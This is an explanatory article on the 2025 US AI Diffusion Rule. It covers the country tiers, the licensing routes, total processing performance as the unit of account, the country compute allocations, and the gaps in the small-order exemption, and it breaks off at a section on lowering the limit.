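# Country Compute Caps and Validated End-User Limits in the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

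## What the AI Diffusion Rule regulated and why

The AI Diffusion Rule was a January 2025 US export regulation that limited how much artificial intelligence (AI) computing power companies could ship to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule mainly covered advanced AI chips, which are processors at or above a performance threshold in US regulations. Developers connect thousands of these chips, such as Nvidia's H100, to train large AI models. Under earlier controls, whether BIS allowed an export depended mainly on who the buyer was and where. The rule made it depend on quantity as well. Most countries received a quota of computing power for 2025 to 2027, and data-center operators that BIS had approved received separate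 limits.

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

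### How US export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce its export control powers. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, may require a license before anyone moves a listed item, investigates violations, and enforces the rules. On the list, advanced AI chips have the code 3A090.a, and the boards and computers that contain them have the code 4A090.a.

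An export license is permission from BIS for a particular transaction, and the exporter must apply for it. A license exception is a standing permission in BIS's regulations. It allows an exporter to ship without applying for a license if the shipment meets the exception's conditions, which often include certificates and notices.

US export controls can cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which pass an item to someone else within the same foreign country. They can also cover goods that have never been in the United States, such as Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule brings foreign-made chips under US jurisdiction if their makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule extended that provision for advanced chips to every destination, so a sale from a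 Taiwanese factory to a Brazilian data center needed American authorization.

BIS also announces in advance how it will review each class of application. Under a presumption of approval, it expects to grant the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Case-by-case review falls between these two, while a policy of denial is stricter than a presumption of denial and leaves the applicant little room to argue. BIS can change these review policies without changing the license requirement. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

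### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The controls that led to the 2025 rule began in October 2022, when BIS required a license to send advanced chips, computers containing them and some chip-making equipment to China or to certain companies on the Entity List. That list names foreign parties that Commerce has placed under special restrictions. BIS found that China could use the chips to improve weapons design and testing, modernize its military and run surveillance that violated human rights. It judged that even small numbers of chips could serve these purposes.

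A year later, BIS revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule. The technical changes included new parameters for deciding which chips BIS restricts, a notification requirement for some chips just below the threshold, and an exemption for consumer uses, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

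BIS also extended the license requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, three official lists of countries of concern that together include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Group D:5 covers countries under US arms embargoes, including China. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country now needed a license for advanced chips wherever in the world it took delivery.

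In October 2024 BIS added an easier way to export advanced chips to customers it trusted. It already had a Validated End User program for India and China, which let suppliers ship to a vetted customer without a separate license each time. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS opened the program to data centers in countries where advanced chips needed a license, except D:5 countries. An applicant had to describe its customers, its physical and computer security and its supply chain, and accept on-site reviews by US officials. Its government had to give the US government assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. An approved operator needed separate authorization to reexport its chips to a third party.

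### Large clusters in other countries

These measures left much of the world unrestricted. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil with no parent company in an embargoed country could buy ten or a hundred thousand advanced chips without a license. BIS had concentrated on small quantities going to a few destinations of concern. In the year before the rule, BIS, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and the intelligence agencies studied the implications of large quantities going everywhere else.

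Training an AI model adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS treated the amount of computation used in training as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, while allowing that better measures might appear. It expected developers to keep increasing the scale of their largest models by several multiples a year. If all this holds, controlling where large clusters of chips go also gives some control over where the most capable models can be developed. BIS feared that such models could help people without expertise develop chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks, and serve foreign militaries and surveillance states.

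The second concern was diversion, meaning that chips sold to an acceptable buyer end up with an unacceptable one. The published evidence for this is thin. BIS cites "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips, but gives no figures. Such subsidiaries had needed a license anywhere in the world since the 2023 revision, so any later purchases of this kind would suggest weak detection more than a gap in the rules. The rule's worldwide license requirement could help with detection. BIS argued that it would let officials examine any risky transaction and see where advanced chips were, who had them and what they were used for.

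BIS saw benefits as well as dangers in foreign clusters. It accepted that American developers might need to build some of their own large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted foreign companies could obtain large numbers of chips. It therefore chose quotas and vetting for most countries instead of a ban.

### The stated aims

BIS said its purpose was to "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". It wanted to reduce the risk that "countries of concern", meaning Macau and the D:5 group, would obtain the most advanced models or the means to make them, while still letting companies it had validated benefit from those models. It also wanted the United States to keep its technological leadership, which the 2018 act treats as a matter of national security.

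Two further aims shaped the rule's design. First, BIS expected that spreading the technology in stages would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread around the world. The quotas were therefore meant to keep most buyers somewhat behind the frontier, though BIS left them free to develop any model short of it. Second, BIS hoped that modest country quotas would push operators to apply for validated status, which offered far more chips in return for security commitments.

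The White House stated the commercial purpose more bluntly in its fact sheet of 13 January 2025. It wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and spoke of "keeping frontier training at home". In its own text, BIS put less emphasis on this purpose and mostly cited the risks of diversion and misuse.

Alongside the chip controls, BIS placed a license requirement on the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Applications to send these weights to recipients based outside the United States and its listed allies faced a presumption of denial. BIS left access to models through apps and programming interfaces unchanged, so users in countries under quota could still work with the best American models.

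### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted countries into three groups. Commentators called them tiers, and the term became common, though BIS referred to lists and supplements in the regulations.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria for the list. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an environment in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States.

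Tier 3 was Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing strict rules for them, including a presumption that license applications for advanced AI chips would be denied.

All other countries were in Tier 2, about 120 of them according to *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), by the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. They included India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, as well as European Union members such as Poland and Portugal. If a Tier 2 government gave Washington assurances on security and export controls, BIS would raise the country's quota by up to 100 percent. BIS created a list for such countries, but it was empty when the rule came out, according to the copy of the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

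The rule's treatment of a company depended on both where its data center was and where its ultimate parent was headquartered. A German subsidiary of a Brazilian company therefore did not count as a Tier 1 buyer, and a Chinese-owned company in Germany faced the same presumption of denial as its parent in China.

### The lawful routes to a foreign data center

BIS first required a license for advanced AI chips to every destination in the world, the closest allies included, and then opened ways around or through that requirement. An advanced AI chip could lawfully reach a data center outside the United States in five main ways:

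- **Tier 1 exception (License Exception AIA):** a company with both its site and its ultimate parent in Tier 1 could receive chips without a license and without a quota, once it had certified how it would use them.
- **Small order (License Exception LPP):** a buyer outside Tier 3, and without a Tier 3 parent, could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and these did not count against its country's quota.
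- **License within the country allocation:** a Tier 2 buyer without validated status could apply for a license under a presumption of approval until its country had used up its quota, after which BIS applied a policy of denial.
- **Universal Validated End User (UVEU):** an approved operator with its headquarters in Tier 1 could build data centers in any country outside Tier 3, within limits that BIS set as shares of the operator's own total computing power.
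- **National Validated End User (NVEU):** an operator with its headquarters anywhere outside Tier 3 could win approval for one named country, with a fixed ceiling on the computing power it had there.

Shipments to both kinds of validated operator did not count toward the country quotas, as BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Another exception let chips move through factories and warehouses in the supply chain without a license, but it did not cover using them to train models.

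The Tier 1 exception was the widest of the five. Its full name was Artificial Intelligence Authorization, and the White House described its effect as "no restrictions" on chip sales to the 18 allies. That was a little too simple. The exporter first had to tell the buyer how the control list classified the chips, and then to obtain a one-time certificate from the company that would own them. In it the owner agreed not to do any of the following without permission from BIS:

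- send the chips to an end use or end user that US export rules prohibited;
- pass them to a company with its site, headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 1;
- rent out computing power to such a company for training a model above the 10^26 threshold.

The exporter then had to notify the owner in writing with each shipment. It had to send the certificate to BIS only for buyers receiving a cumulative total of chips equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. For most allied companies, this meant signing a form, but the clause on renting also governed what a buyer did with its chips after delivery. A French cloud company could serve customers in India, but under the certificate it could not let an Indian developer train a frontier model on its machines.

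How a Tier 2 buyer could obtain chips depended largely on the size of the order. A Polish data-center company without validated status could have received 1,000 H100s in a year as a small order, provided that they came directly from the exporter and not through a distributor. For 20,000, it would have needed a license, and the chips would have counted against the quota shared by all Polish buyers that needed licenses. An order for 150,000 would have exceeded Poland's entire quota, even after an agreement with Washington, so the company would have had to become a National Validated End User and wait until its own ceiling had risen far enough. An American cloud company building in Poland would instead have applied for Universal Validated End User status, and its limit there would have depended on how much computing power it owned worldwide.

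## Total processing performance as the unit of account

BIS set its quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a unit that combines the peak speed of a chip's arithmetic with the bit length of the numbers it works on. Exporters had to state the TPP of each item in their license applications, and BIS used the same unit in its public dashboard of country quotas. US export rules continued to use TPP after the quotas ended, and in 2026 they included a threshold of 12 million TPP.

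### The formula

The exact definition is in a companion rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published on 16 January 2025, a day after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register. For each processing unit on a chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry, by convention, counts each multiply-accumulate computation as two operations. 2 × MacTOPS therefore usually matches the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet, in trillions of operations per second.

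The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process more of them per second.

Four further rules settle which figures to use:

- If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter calculates the TPP for each and takes the highest.
- If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPP.
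- The speed is the highest that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure.
- For chips that can also process sparse matrices (tables of numbers with many zeros, some of which the chip can skip), the exporter uses the speed for dense matrices.

The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on dense matrices of 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,830. The TPP is the same with 16-bit numbers, because the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Nvidia also advertises a speed for sparse matrices that is twice as high, and using it by mistake would double the TPP.

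BIS's October 2022 controls used an earlier measure, "bits × TOPS", which is the bit length multiplied by trillions of operations per second. Companies complained that BIS had not defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. An exporter could not be sure whether a multiply-accumulate computation was one operation or two, which could change a chip's rating by a factor of two. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with TPP in its October 2023 revision. It had considered writing a practitioner's guide to the old measure but decided that a simpler calculation would be better.

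### Which chips counted

Only chips that met the 3A090.a threshold used up quota. A chip could meet it in either of two ways:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic circuits that use modern three-dimensional transistors. The density test covers small chips that are powerful for their size. Without it, a designer could split a powerful processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

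Chips that met neither test did not count, and neither did chips not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP was below 4,800. Some gaming processors exceed that threshold, but BIS extended an existing license exception so that companies could ship them to most of the world without a license. These shipments did not use up a country's quota, because BIS counted only the TPP it had licensed.

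The exporter calculated the TPP of a server or circuit board by adding up the TPP of its chips. A server with eight H100s counted as about 127,000 TPP.

### From TPP to numbers of chips

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) attributes the choice of unit to differences in the size of individual chips. A quota of 50,000 chips would have allowed a buyer of the newest model far more computing power than a buyer of an old one. It would also have left unclear what counts as one chip, since Nvidia now builds some processors from two pieces of silicon in a single package. TPP avoids this problem because the total is the same however the maker divides the silicon.

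The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and its accompanying statements convert the country quota to 50,000 "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, such as the H100), or 100,000 for a country with a government-to-government arrangement. Dividing each quota by its chip count gives about 15,800 TPP per chip, the rating of an H100.

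BIS probably chose round numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP. Its quarterly ceilings for National Validated End Users, which run from 633 million to 5.064 billion TPP, are all exact multiples of 15,825, which is about the TPP of one H100. The first ceiling is equivalent to 40,000 H100s and the last to 320,000.

The table converts the main limits into H100s, and then into newer chips with two, four and eight times the H100's rating.

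| Limit | TPP | H100s | Chips rated 2× | Chips rated 4× | Chips rated 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 850 | 425 | 210 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 | 6,250 |
| Country allocation with a government-to-government arrangement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| National Validated End User ceiling, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

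Chips improve quickly enough for these columns to matter. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips had doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a new chip has twice the rating of one released about 17 months earlier and four times the rating of one released just under three years earlier, roughly the period the country quotas covered. The H100 belongs to a generation from 2022, and Nvidia had already introduced the next one in 2024, before BIS issued the rule.

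A buyer who could import only 12,500 new chips instead of 50,000 H100s would have lost no computing power by this measure. The buyer would probably also have had lower running costs, because speed had grown much faster than power consumption, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found. A fixed quota in TPP therefore gave buyers a reason to wait for the newest chips. A country's quota also would not grow as technology improved, while the clusters that leading developers used for training kept getting larger.

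### Memory and low-precision arithmetic

TPP covers only arithmetic. A chip also has to move data between its processor and memory, and for some work this takes longer than the calculations. Suppose two chips both have a TPP of 16,000, but one can read 2 terabytes per second from memory and the other 4. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new word or part of a word. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, each read takes at least 50 milliseconds on the first chip and 25 on the second. The second chip can be twice as fast at this task, yet both use the same amount of quota. The difference is usually much smaller in training, where the chip does more calculations with each piece of data it reads.

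BIS left memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, out of the quotas, although it knew that bandwidth was important. In the same rule, it began asking exporters for a chip's bandwidth when they gave notice of certain shipments to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and officials checked whether the figure exceeded 1,000 gigabytes per second.

The gap between processing speed and memory bandwidth has been widening. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If both trends continue for three years, speed will rise by a factor of about 4.3 and bandwidth by about 1.9, so the bandwidth per unit of TPP will fall by more than half. TPP would then overstate how useful a quota is to a cloud company that mainly runs finished models for customers.

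TPP can also overstate how useful a chip is for training at higher precision if the chip is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips have supported 4-bit calculations directly since the 2024 generation. If a chip runs twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, its TPP stays the same, because the halved length cancels out the doubled speed. But a designer can add circuits that speed up only 4-bit work. Suppose a chip performs 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 40,000, and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. Its official TPP is 60,000, because the highest value counts. A buyer who needs 8-bit or 16-bit precision for training would use 50 percent more quota without getting any more speed.

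Even so, weighting operations by bit length is better than only counting them. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's progress, because it compares the 16-bit speeds of older chips with the 4-bit speeds of newer ones, which gives a growth estimate nearly twice as high as theirs. TPP greatly reduces this distortion but cannot remove it when a designer favors one bit length.

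### Chips just below the threshold

BIS applied the threshold to each chip separately, so a large cluster of chips just below it did not count toward a country's quota. A data center in Brazil could have bought 168,000 chips without a license if each had a TPP of 4,700 and a performance density just under 5.92. Together they would have had the same TPP as 50,000 H100s, Brazil's entire quota, without using any of it.

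This would have been an expensive way around the rule. To stay under the density limit, each chip would have needed at least 794 square millimeters of logic circuits. Each of these very large chips would have had less than a third of the H100's performance, so the buyer would have had to pay for more than three times as many, along with the equipment to connect them. The disadvantage could be greater in practice. Before a recent change in the regulations, Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at a factor of 23.6.

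A large cluster's performance also depends on how fast its chips exchange data. The 2022 version of the control included a chip's data transfer rate, but by January 2025 BIS was using only TPP and performance density. Chips below the threshold would therefore have stayed outside the quota even if a buyer had connected them with very fast links.

### Custom chips made by cloud companies

The definition covers the AI chips that several cloud companies design for their own data centers, as well as Nvidia's products. BIS lists tensor processing units, the type Google makes, along with neural processors and application-specific chips.

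Finding the right number is difficult because the rule requires exporters to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and a company that never sells its chips has less reason to publish either. BIS would then depend on figures from the same company that the quota limits.

In the companion rule, BIS addressed a similar problem in chip manufacturing by telling manufacturers to presume that any advanced logic chip they made met the 3A090.a threshold unless they had acceptable evidence that it did not. This could be a datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density from one of 33 approved designers, which included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It could also be a transistor count by the manufacturer or an approved packaging company, which could clear a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors. The count did not depend on the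 designer's performance claims, but it could only help show that a chip was below the threshold and could not give the TPP of a chip above it.

Custom chips in an American data center also raised the amount of computing power that a cloud company could place abroad. According to the regulatory text in AGORA, BIS measured a Universal Validated End User's foreign share against the TPP of all the 3A090.a chips that its corporate group owned, and custom chips added to that total.

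### Capacity and use

TPP measures how fast a chip could work under ideal conditions, so an H100 in a warehouse has the same TPP as one training a model. TPP does not measure how many operations the chip has performed, how much of the time it was busy, or whether the results were useful.

The quotas are hard to relate to the rule's other main threshold, the 10^26 operations that defined the most advanced models. A country's full quota of 50,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second at peak speed, reaching 10^26 in about 23 days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips wait for data, other chips and repairs. At 40 percent of peak, the same run would take about 58 days. With 8-bit numbers, the chips could perform twice as many operations per second, although their TPP would be unchanged.

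The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. BIS acknowledged that some developers had found better algorithms that produced more capable models from the same computing resources. A developer could make such improvements on chips it already had, without using more of its country's quota.

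## Country allocations and the exemption for small orders

Each Tier 2 country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS set it in section 742.6(b)(10) of the export regulations, which covers how officials review license applications. BIS used the allocation as the threshold for switching from one review policy to another. It did not entitle a country to any chips, and the host government had no role in dividing it among local buyers.

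BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of approval until it had licensed 790 million TPP to a country, and under a policy of denial after that. The regulatory text in AGORA has no stage in between. A Chilean company ordering 1,000 H100s could expect approval one week and refusal the next if another company's large order had used up the rest of the country's allocation.

A country could use its entire 790 million TPP allocation in 2025 and have nothing left for the next two years, because BIS did not divide it into annual installments. Buyers had a reason to wait for newer chips, but they shared one allocation, so anyone who waited risked finding it used up.

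BIS published a three-year figure to make the limits predictable. It set no figure for 2028 onward and planned to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

### Licensed exports and chips already in place

To track each country's allocation, BIS added up the TPP of the advanced AI chips it had licensed to that country since the start of 2025. It ignored chips that had arrived earlier, although its term for the allocation, "cumulative installed base", sounds like a limit on the chips a country has at any one time.

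Suppose one country had 40,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and another had none. BIS could license 50,000 more to each, leaving them with 90,000 and 50,000. Under a 50,000-chip limit on the installed base, the first country could have added only 10,000.

The phrase seems to have had a narrower purpose. In the same passage, BIS explained that the allocation was not "newly available TPP in addition to previous-year installed bases". A country could receive 790 million TPP over the whole period, not each year. If BIS licensed 300 million in 2025 and 300 million in 2026, 190 million would remain for 2027. The preamble, BIS's explanation at the front of the rule, confusingly refers to a total for "a given calendar year", but the regulation itself specifies a cumulative count, and regulatory text normally takes precedence over a preamble.

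By 10 February 2025, BIS had also changed the starting date on its website from 1 January to 13 January, the date the rule took effect.

The compliance delay mattered more than those twelve days. Exporters did not have to follow the new license requirement until 15 May. Until then, they could ship chips to Brazil without a license, so BIS had no licensed TPP to add to Brazil's total. BIS could start counting in January only for countries where the 2023 controls already required export licenses, such as Saudi Arabia. Commerce gave up enforcement on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, so the count probably never covered ordinary purchases in most Tier 2 countries.

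### What used up the allocation

BIS charged licensed chips to the country that would host them. The table shows how it treated the main kinds of shipment.

| Shipment | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips for a Tier 2 data center without validated status | Yes | BIS added their TPP to the host country's total |
| Small orders under License Exception LPP | No | The exporter needed no license |
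| Chips for a Universal or National Validated End User | No | The operator had its own limits |
| Chips for a Tier 1 company's site in a Tier 1 country | No | Tier 1 countries had no allocation |
| Chips in factories and warehouses awaiting sale | No | A separate exception covered the supply chain |
| Chips delivered before 2025 | No | BIS started its count in 2025 |

BIS required companies to record the controlled items entering and leaving each factory or warehouse, and to update the record at least every six months. Without the exception, a country that assembled servers for export could have used up its allocation on machines that its own companies never kept.

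The exclusion of validated operators could also help smaller buyers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gave the example of G42, an Emirati technology company that could apply for its own, much higher limit. If G42 succeeded, its later imports would not count against the Emirati allocation, leaving more for other buyers. Carnegie saw this as an incentive for foreign companies to adopt American standards.

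Because of these exclusions, the allocation of 790 million TPP applied only to buyers whose orders were too large for the exemption and who had not obtained validated status. A country's total computing power could therefore exceed its allocation. In Poland, for example, several validated operators could build, each within its own limits, while hundreds of other companies placed small orders.

### Who kept the running total

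BIS itself tracked how much of each country's allocation had been used, based on documents that exporters supplied. An exporter had to apply separately for each country with an allocation. If a Brazilian group ordered servers for sites in Brazil and Chile, its supplier had to file two applications.

The exporter also had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract for the actual quantity. BIS generally limited the license to that quantity and gave the exporter one year to ship. These conditions made it harder for a dealer to reserve a country's whole allocation before finding any customers. Hoarding was still possible, because a buyer could sign a purchase order conditional on BIS granting the license without risking much money.

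A public dashboard listed each country's allocation and the TPP that BIS had licensed so far, so exporters could see how much remained. BIS promised "timely updates" but no fixed schedule. The dashboard did not show how much TPP competitors had requested in pending applications.

Neither section 742.6(b)(10) nor the preamble sets an order for competing applications. Suppose Chile had 100 million TPP left and two exporters applied, one for 80 million and the other for 60 million. BIS could not approve both in full without exceeding the allocation. It had not announced whether it would favor the earlier application, the smaller one or the one with the more useful purpose, or whether it would approve part of an order. Since BIS counted chips when it licensed them, the application that cleared review first would probably have had priority. That would have favored well-known buyers whose applications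 raised few questions, and a company with a complicated ownership structure could have lost priority while officials checked it.

### Scrapped, resold and undelivered chips

BIS wrote in the preamble that chips would stop counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". The regulation includes this provision for National Validated End Users but not in the paragraph on country allocations. Under that paragraph, BIS adds up the TPP it has licensed and makes no deductions.

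If BIS had licensed 600 million TPP of chips to a country by the end of 2026 and a tenth of them had failed, the country would have had 250 million TPP left under the preamble and 190 million under the regulation, a difference equivalent to about 3,800 H100s. BIS would also have needed to know about the failures. Validated operators had to report their inventory twice a year, but BIS described no procedure for an ordinary buyer to report a broken chip and reclaim the TPP.

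If one Polish company sold a chip to another, the buyer would have needed a new license unless another authorization covered the transfer. Without credit for the first sale, BIS would have counted the same chip twice against Poland's allocation, even though it never left the country. Similarly, if a company moved its chips from Poland to Chile under a new license, BIS would count them against Chile's allocation and, under the preamble's version, credit Poland's.

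The rule also leaves a gap for chips that were licensed but never delivered. BIS counted TPP against a country's allocation when it granted a license, but the customer could later cancel or the exporter could let the license expire. The preamble's list does not include undelivered chips, and the regulation has no other provision for returning their TPP to the country's allocation. BIS could presumably have corrected the dashboard, and the purchase-order requirement should have made such cases less common.

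### How a government could double the allocation

BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent, to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP, under a government-to-government arrangement. The host government had to assure the US government that it was committed to protecting advanced AI chips in a way consistent with US national security interests. BIS did not list the laws, inspections or security measures that would meet this requirement.

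The White House described broader terms than those in the regulation, saying that governments that signed an agreement would align their export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. The regulation does not mention clean energy, which has no obvious connection with preventing chip diversion. A government that wanted a larger allocation would have had to find out in negotiations what US officials expected.

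A government that made commitments also could not be sure of a full doubling. The White House presented the benefit as double the number of chips, but under the regulation BIS "may" raise the allocation "up to 100%". BIS could have offered a 30 percent increase for modest commitments, or held back part of the increase until the government had carried them out.

The Departments of State and Commerce led talks with foreign governments about higher allocations. An exporter could prompt these talks by stating in its license application that it wanted to ship more than a country's allocation allowed and naming the foreign officials to contact. Once the governments agreed, BIS would add the country to a public list and apply the same review policies at the higher limit.

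Even a country allocation doubled by an agreement with Washington was modest beside what validated operators could obtain. A single National Validated End User could have slightly more than 1.58 billion TPP in one country by the end of 2025, about as much as all the ordinary buyers there would have shared over three years under the doubled allocation.

### The small-order exemption

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS considered this well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 16-bit operations.

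Despite its name, the exception covered powerful chips, including the H100, and limited only their combined performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Before the shipment, the buyer certified that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year, and agreed not to pass the chips to a prohibited use or user.
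2. If the shipment amounted to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, the exporter notified BIS by email before sending it.
3. Within 30 days after any shipment, whatever its size, the exporter emailed BIS a copy of the buyer's certificate.
4. When the buyer reached its annual limit, it emailed BIS as well.

The exporter never had to wait for an answer. By contrast, companies had to notify BIS of certain shipments of less powerful chips to China at least 25 days in advance, which gave officials time to examine them.

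The exception excluded Tier 3 buyers. It also required exporters to ship directly to the buyer, so a local distributor could not import 1,700 H100s and sell them in batches. A buyer also could not use the exception to pass its chips to another company in the same country. The notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025) introduced a special code for shipments that exporters declared through the US government's Automated Export System. The system would return an error if an exporter combined the code with an ineligible country or type of product.

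The certificate contained a mistake. According to the preamble, the buyer was supposed to confirm that the new shipment would not take it over the limit, but the regulation's wording covers only chips the buyer has already received. A company that had received 26 million TPP could truthfully sign the form before receiving another 5 million. The shipment would still break the annual limit, but an exporter that relied on the form would have no warning.

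### Thirty small orders and one country allocation

Small orders could add up to more than the country allocation. If 30 unrelated companies in one country each received the maximum, their total for the year would be:

30 × 26.9 million = 807 million TPP

If 30 companies had each bought the maximum in one year, their purchases would have exceeded the country's three-year allocation by 17 million TPP, and BIS would have counted none of them against it. The limit reset each January, so the same 30 companies could have received 2.42 billion TPP by the end of 2027, more than three times the allocation. Ten companies buying the maximum every year would also have exceeded the allocation.

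Despite this comparison, the allocation may still have served a purpose, because BIS was mainly concerned about large clusters. Thirty groups of 1,700 chips in different buildings are much less useful for training a frontier model than 50,000 chips connected by fast links. A country with many medium-sized buyers could have had plenty of computing power for hospitals, banks and research without any single buyer having close to enough to train a frontier model.

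That defense is weaker if the owners put their chips in the same place. BIS applied the limit to each owner and set no limit for a building. Thirty unrelated companies could each have bought 1,700 H100s, placed them in one data center and hired the same firm to run them. They would still have had to obey the general rules on prohibited uses and users. But the exception did not bar them from sharing premises, and they did not have to state on the certificate where the chips would be installed.

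Having chips spread across separate buildings is less of an obstacle to smugglers, who do not need to connect them before resale. Small orders also attracted less scrutiny than license applications. How well BIS could have detected false buyers is a separate question from how much it allowed each genuine buyer to order.

### Split orders and affiliated buyers

A buyer could not get around the limit by splitting an order among several suppliers, because all their shipments counted toward the same total. It also could not split the order among its subsidiaries, because the regulation defines the buyer as the *ultimate parent* with ultimate ownership of the chips. A Brazilian group with a bank, a telephone company and a supermarket chain therefore had one limit of 1,700 H100s for all three. This definition is stricter than the one in the preamble, where BIS described the buyer as the entity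 that owned the chips, which might have given every subsidiary its own limit.

If a national government owned every public hospital and university, it might count as their ultimate parent under this definition, and they would all have to share 1,700 H100s a year. A private university with no parent organization would have its own limit. BIS may not have intended this, but it gave no special definition for public bodies.

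If two groups each owned half of a data-center joint venture, the regulation did not specify which group was the ultimate parent or whether the venture's chips counted toward both groups' limits. Companies with no common owner could coordinate their purchases without sharing a limit.

Buyers with headquarters in Tier 1 had a more generous rule. If such a company owned chips that someone else operated, it could count them toward the operator's limit instead of its own. An American firm could thus lease servers to 20 foreign hospitals and count each server toward the limit of the hospital that ran it. Without this provision, the firm's whole leasing business would have had to fit within 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year, but the provision let one owner have far more than that in small orders if it found enough separate operators.

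A company could also receive a full year's limit of 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January without breaking the rule. An exporter could avoid giving advance notice by sending fewer than about 200 H100s at a time, and nine such shipments would be enough to deliver the year's limit. BIS would receive a copy of the certificate after each shipment, but the standard form had a general description of the goods and no space for their number or TPP.

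### The case for a lower limit

BIS could have reduced all these risks by lowering the annual limit. At 3.2 million TPP, the existing threshold for advance notice, a country would have needed 247 buyers in a year to match its three-year allocation. A smuggling network would have had to set up and maintain many more companies to obtain the same number of chips.

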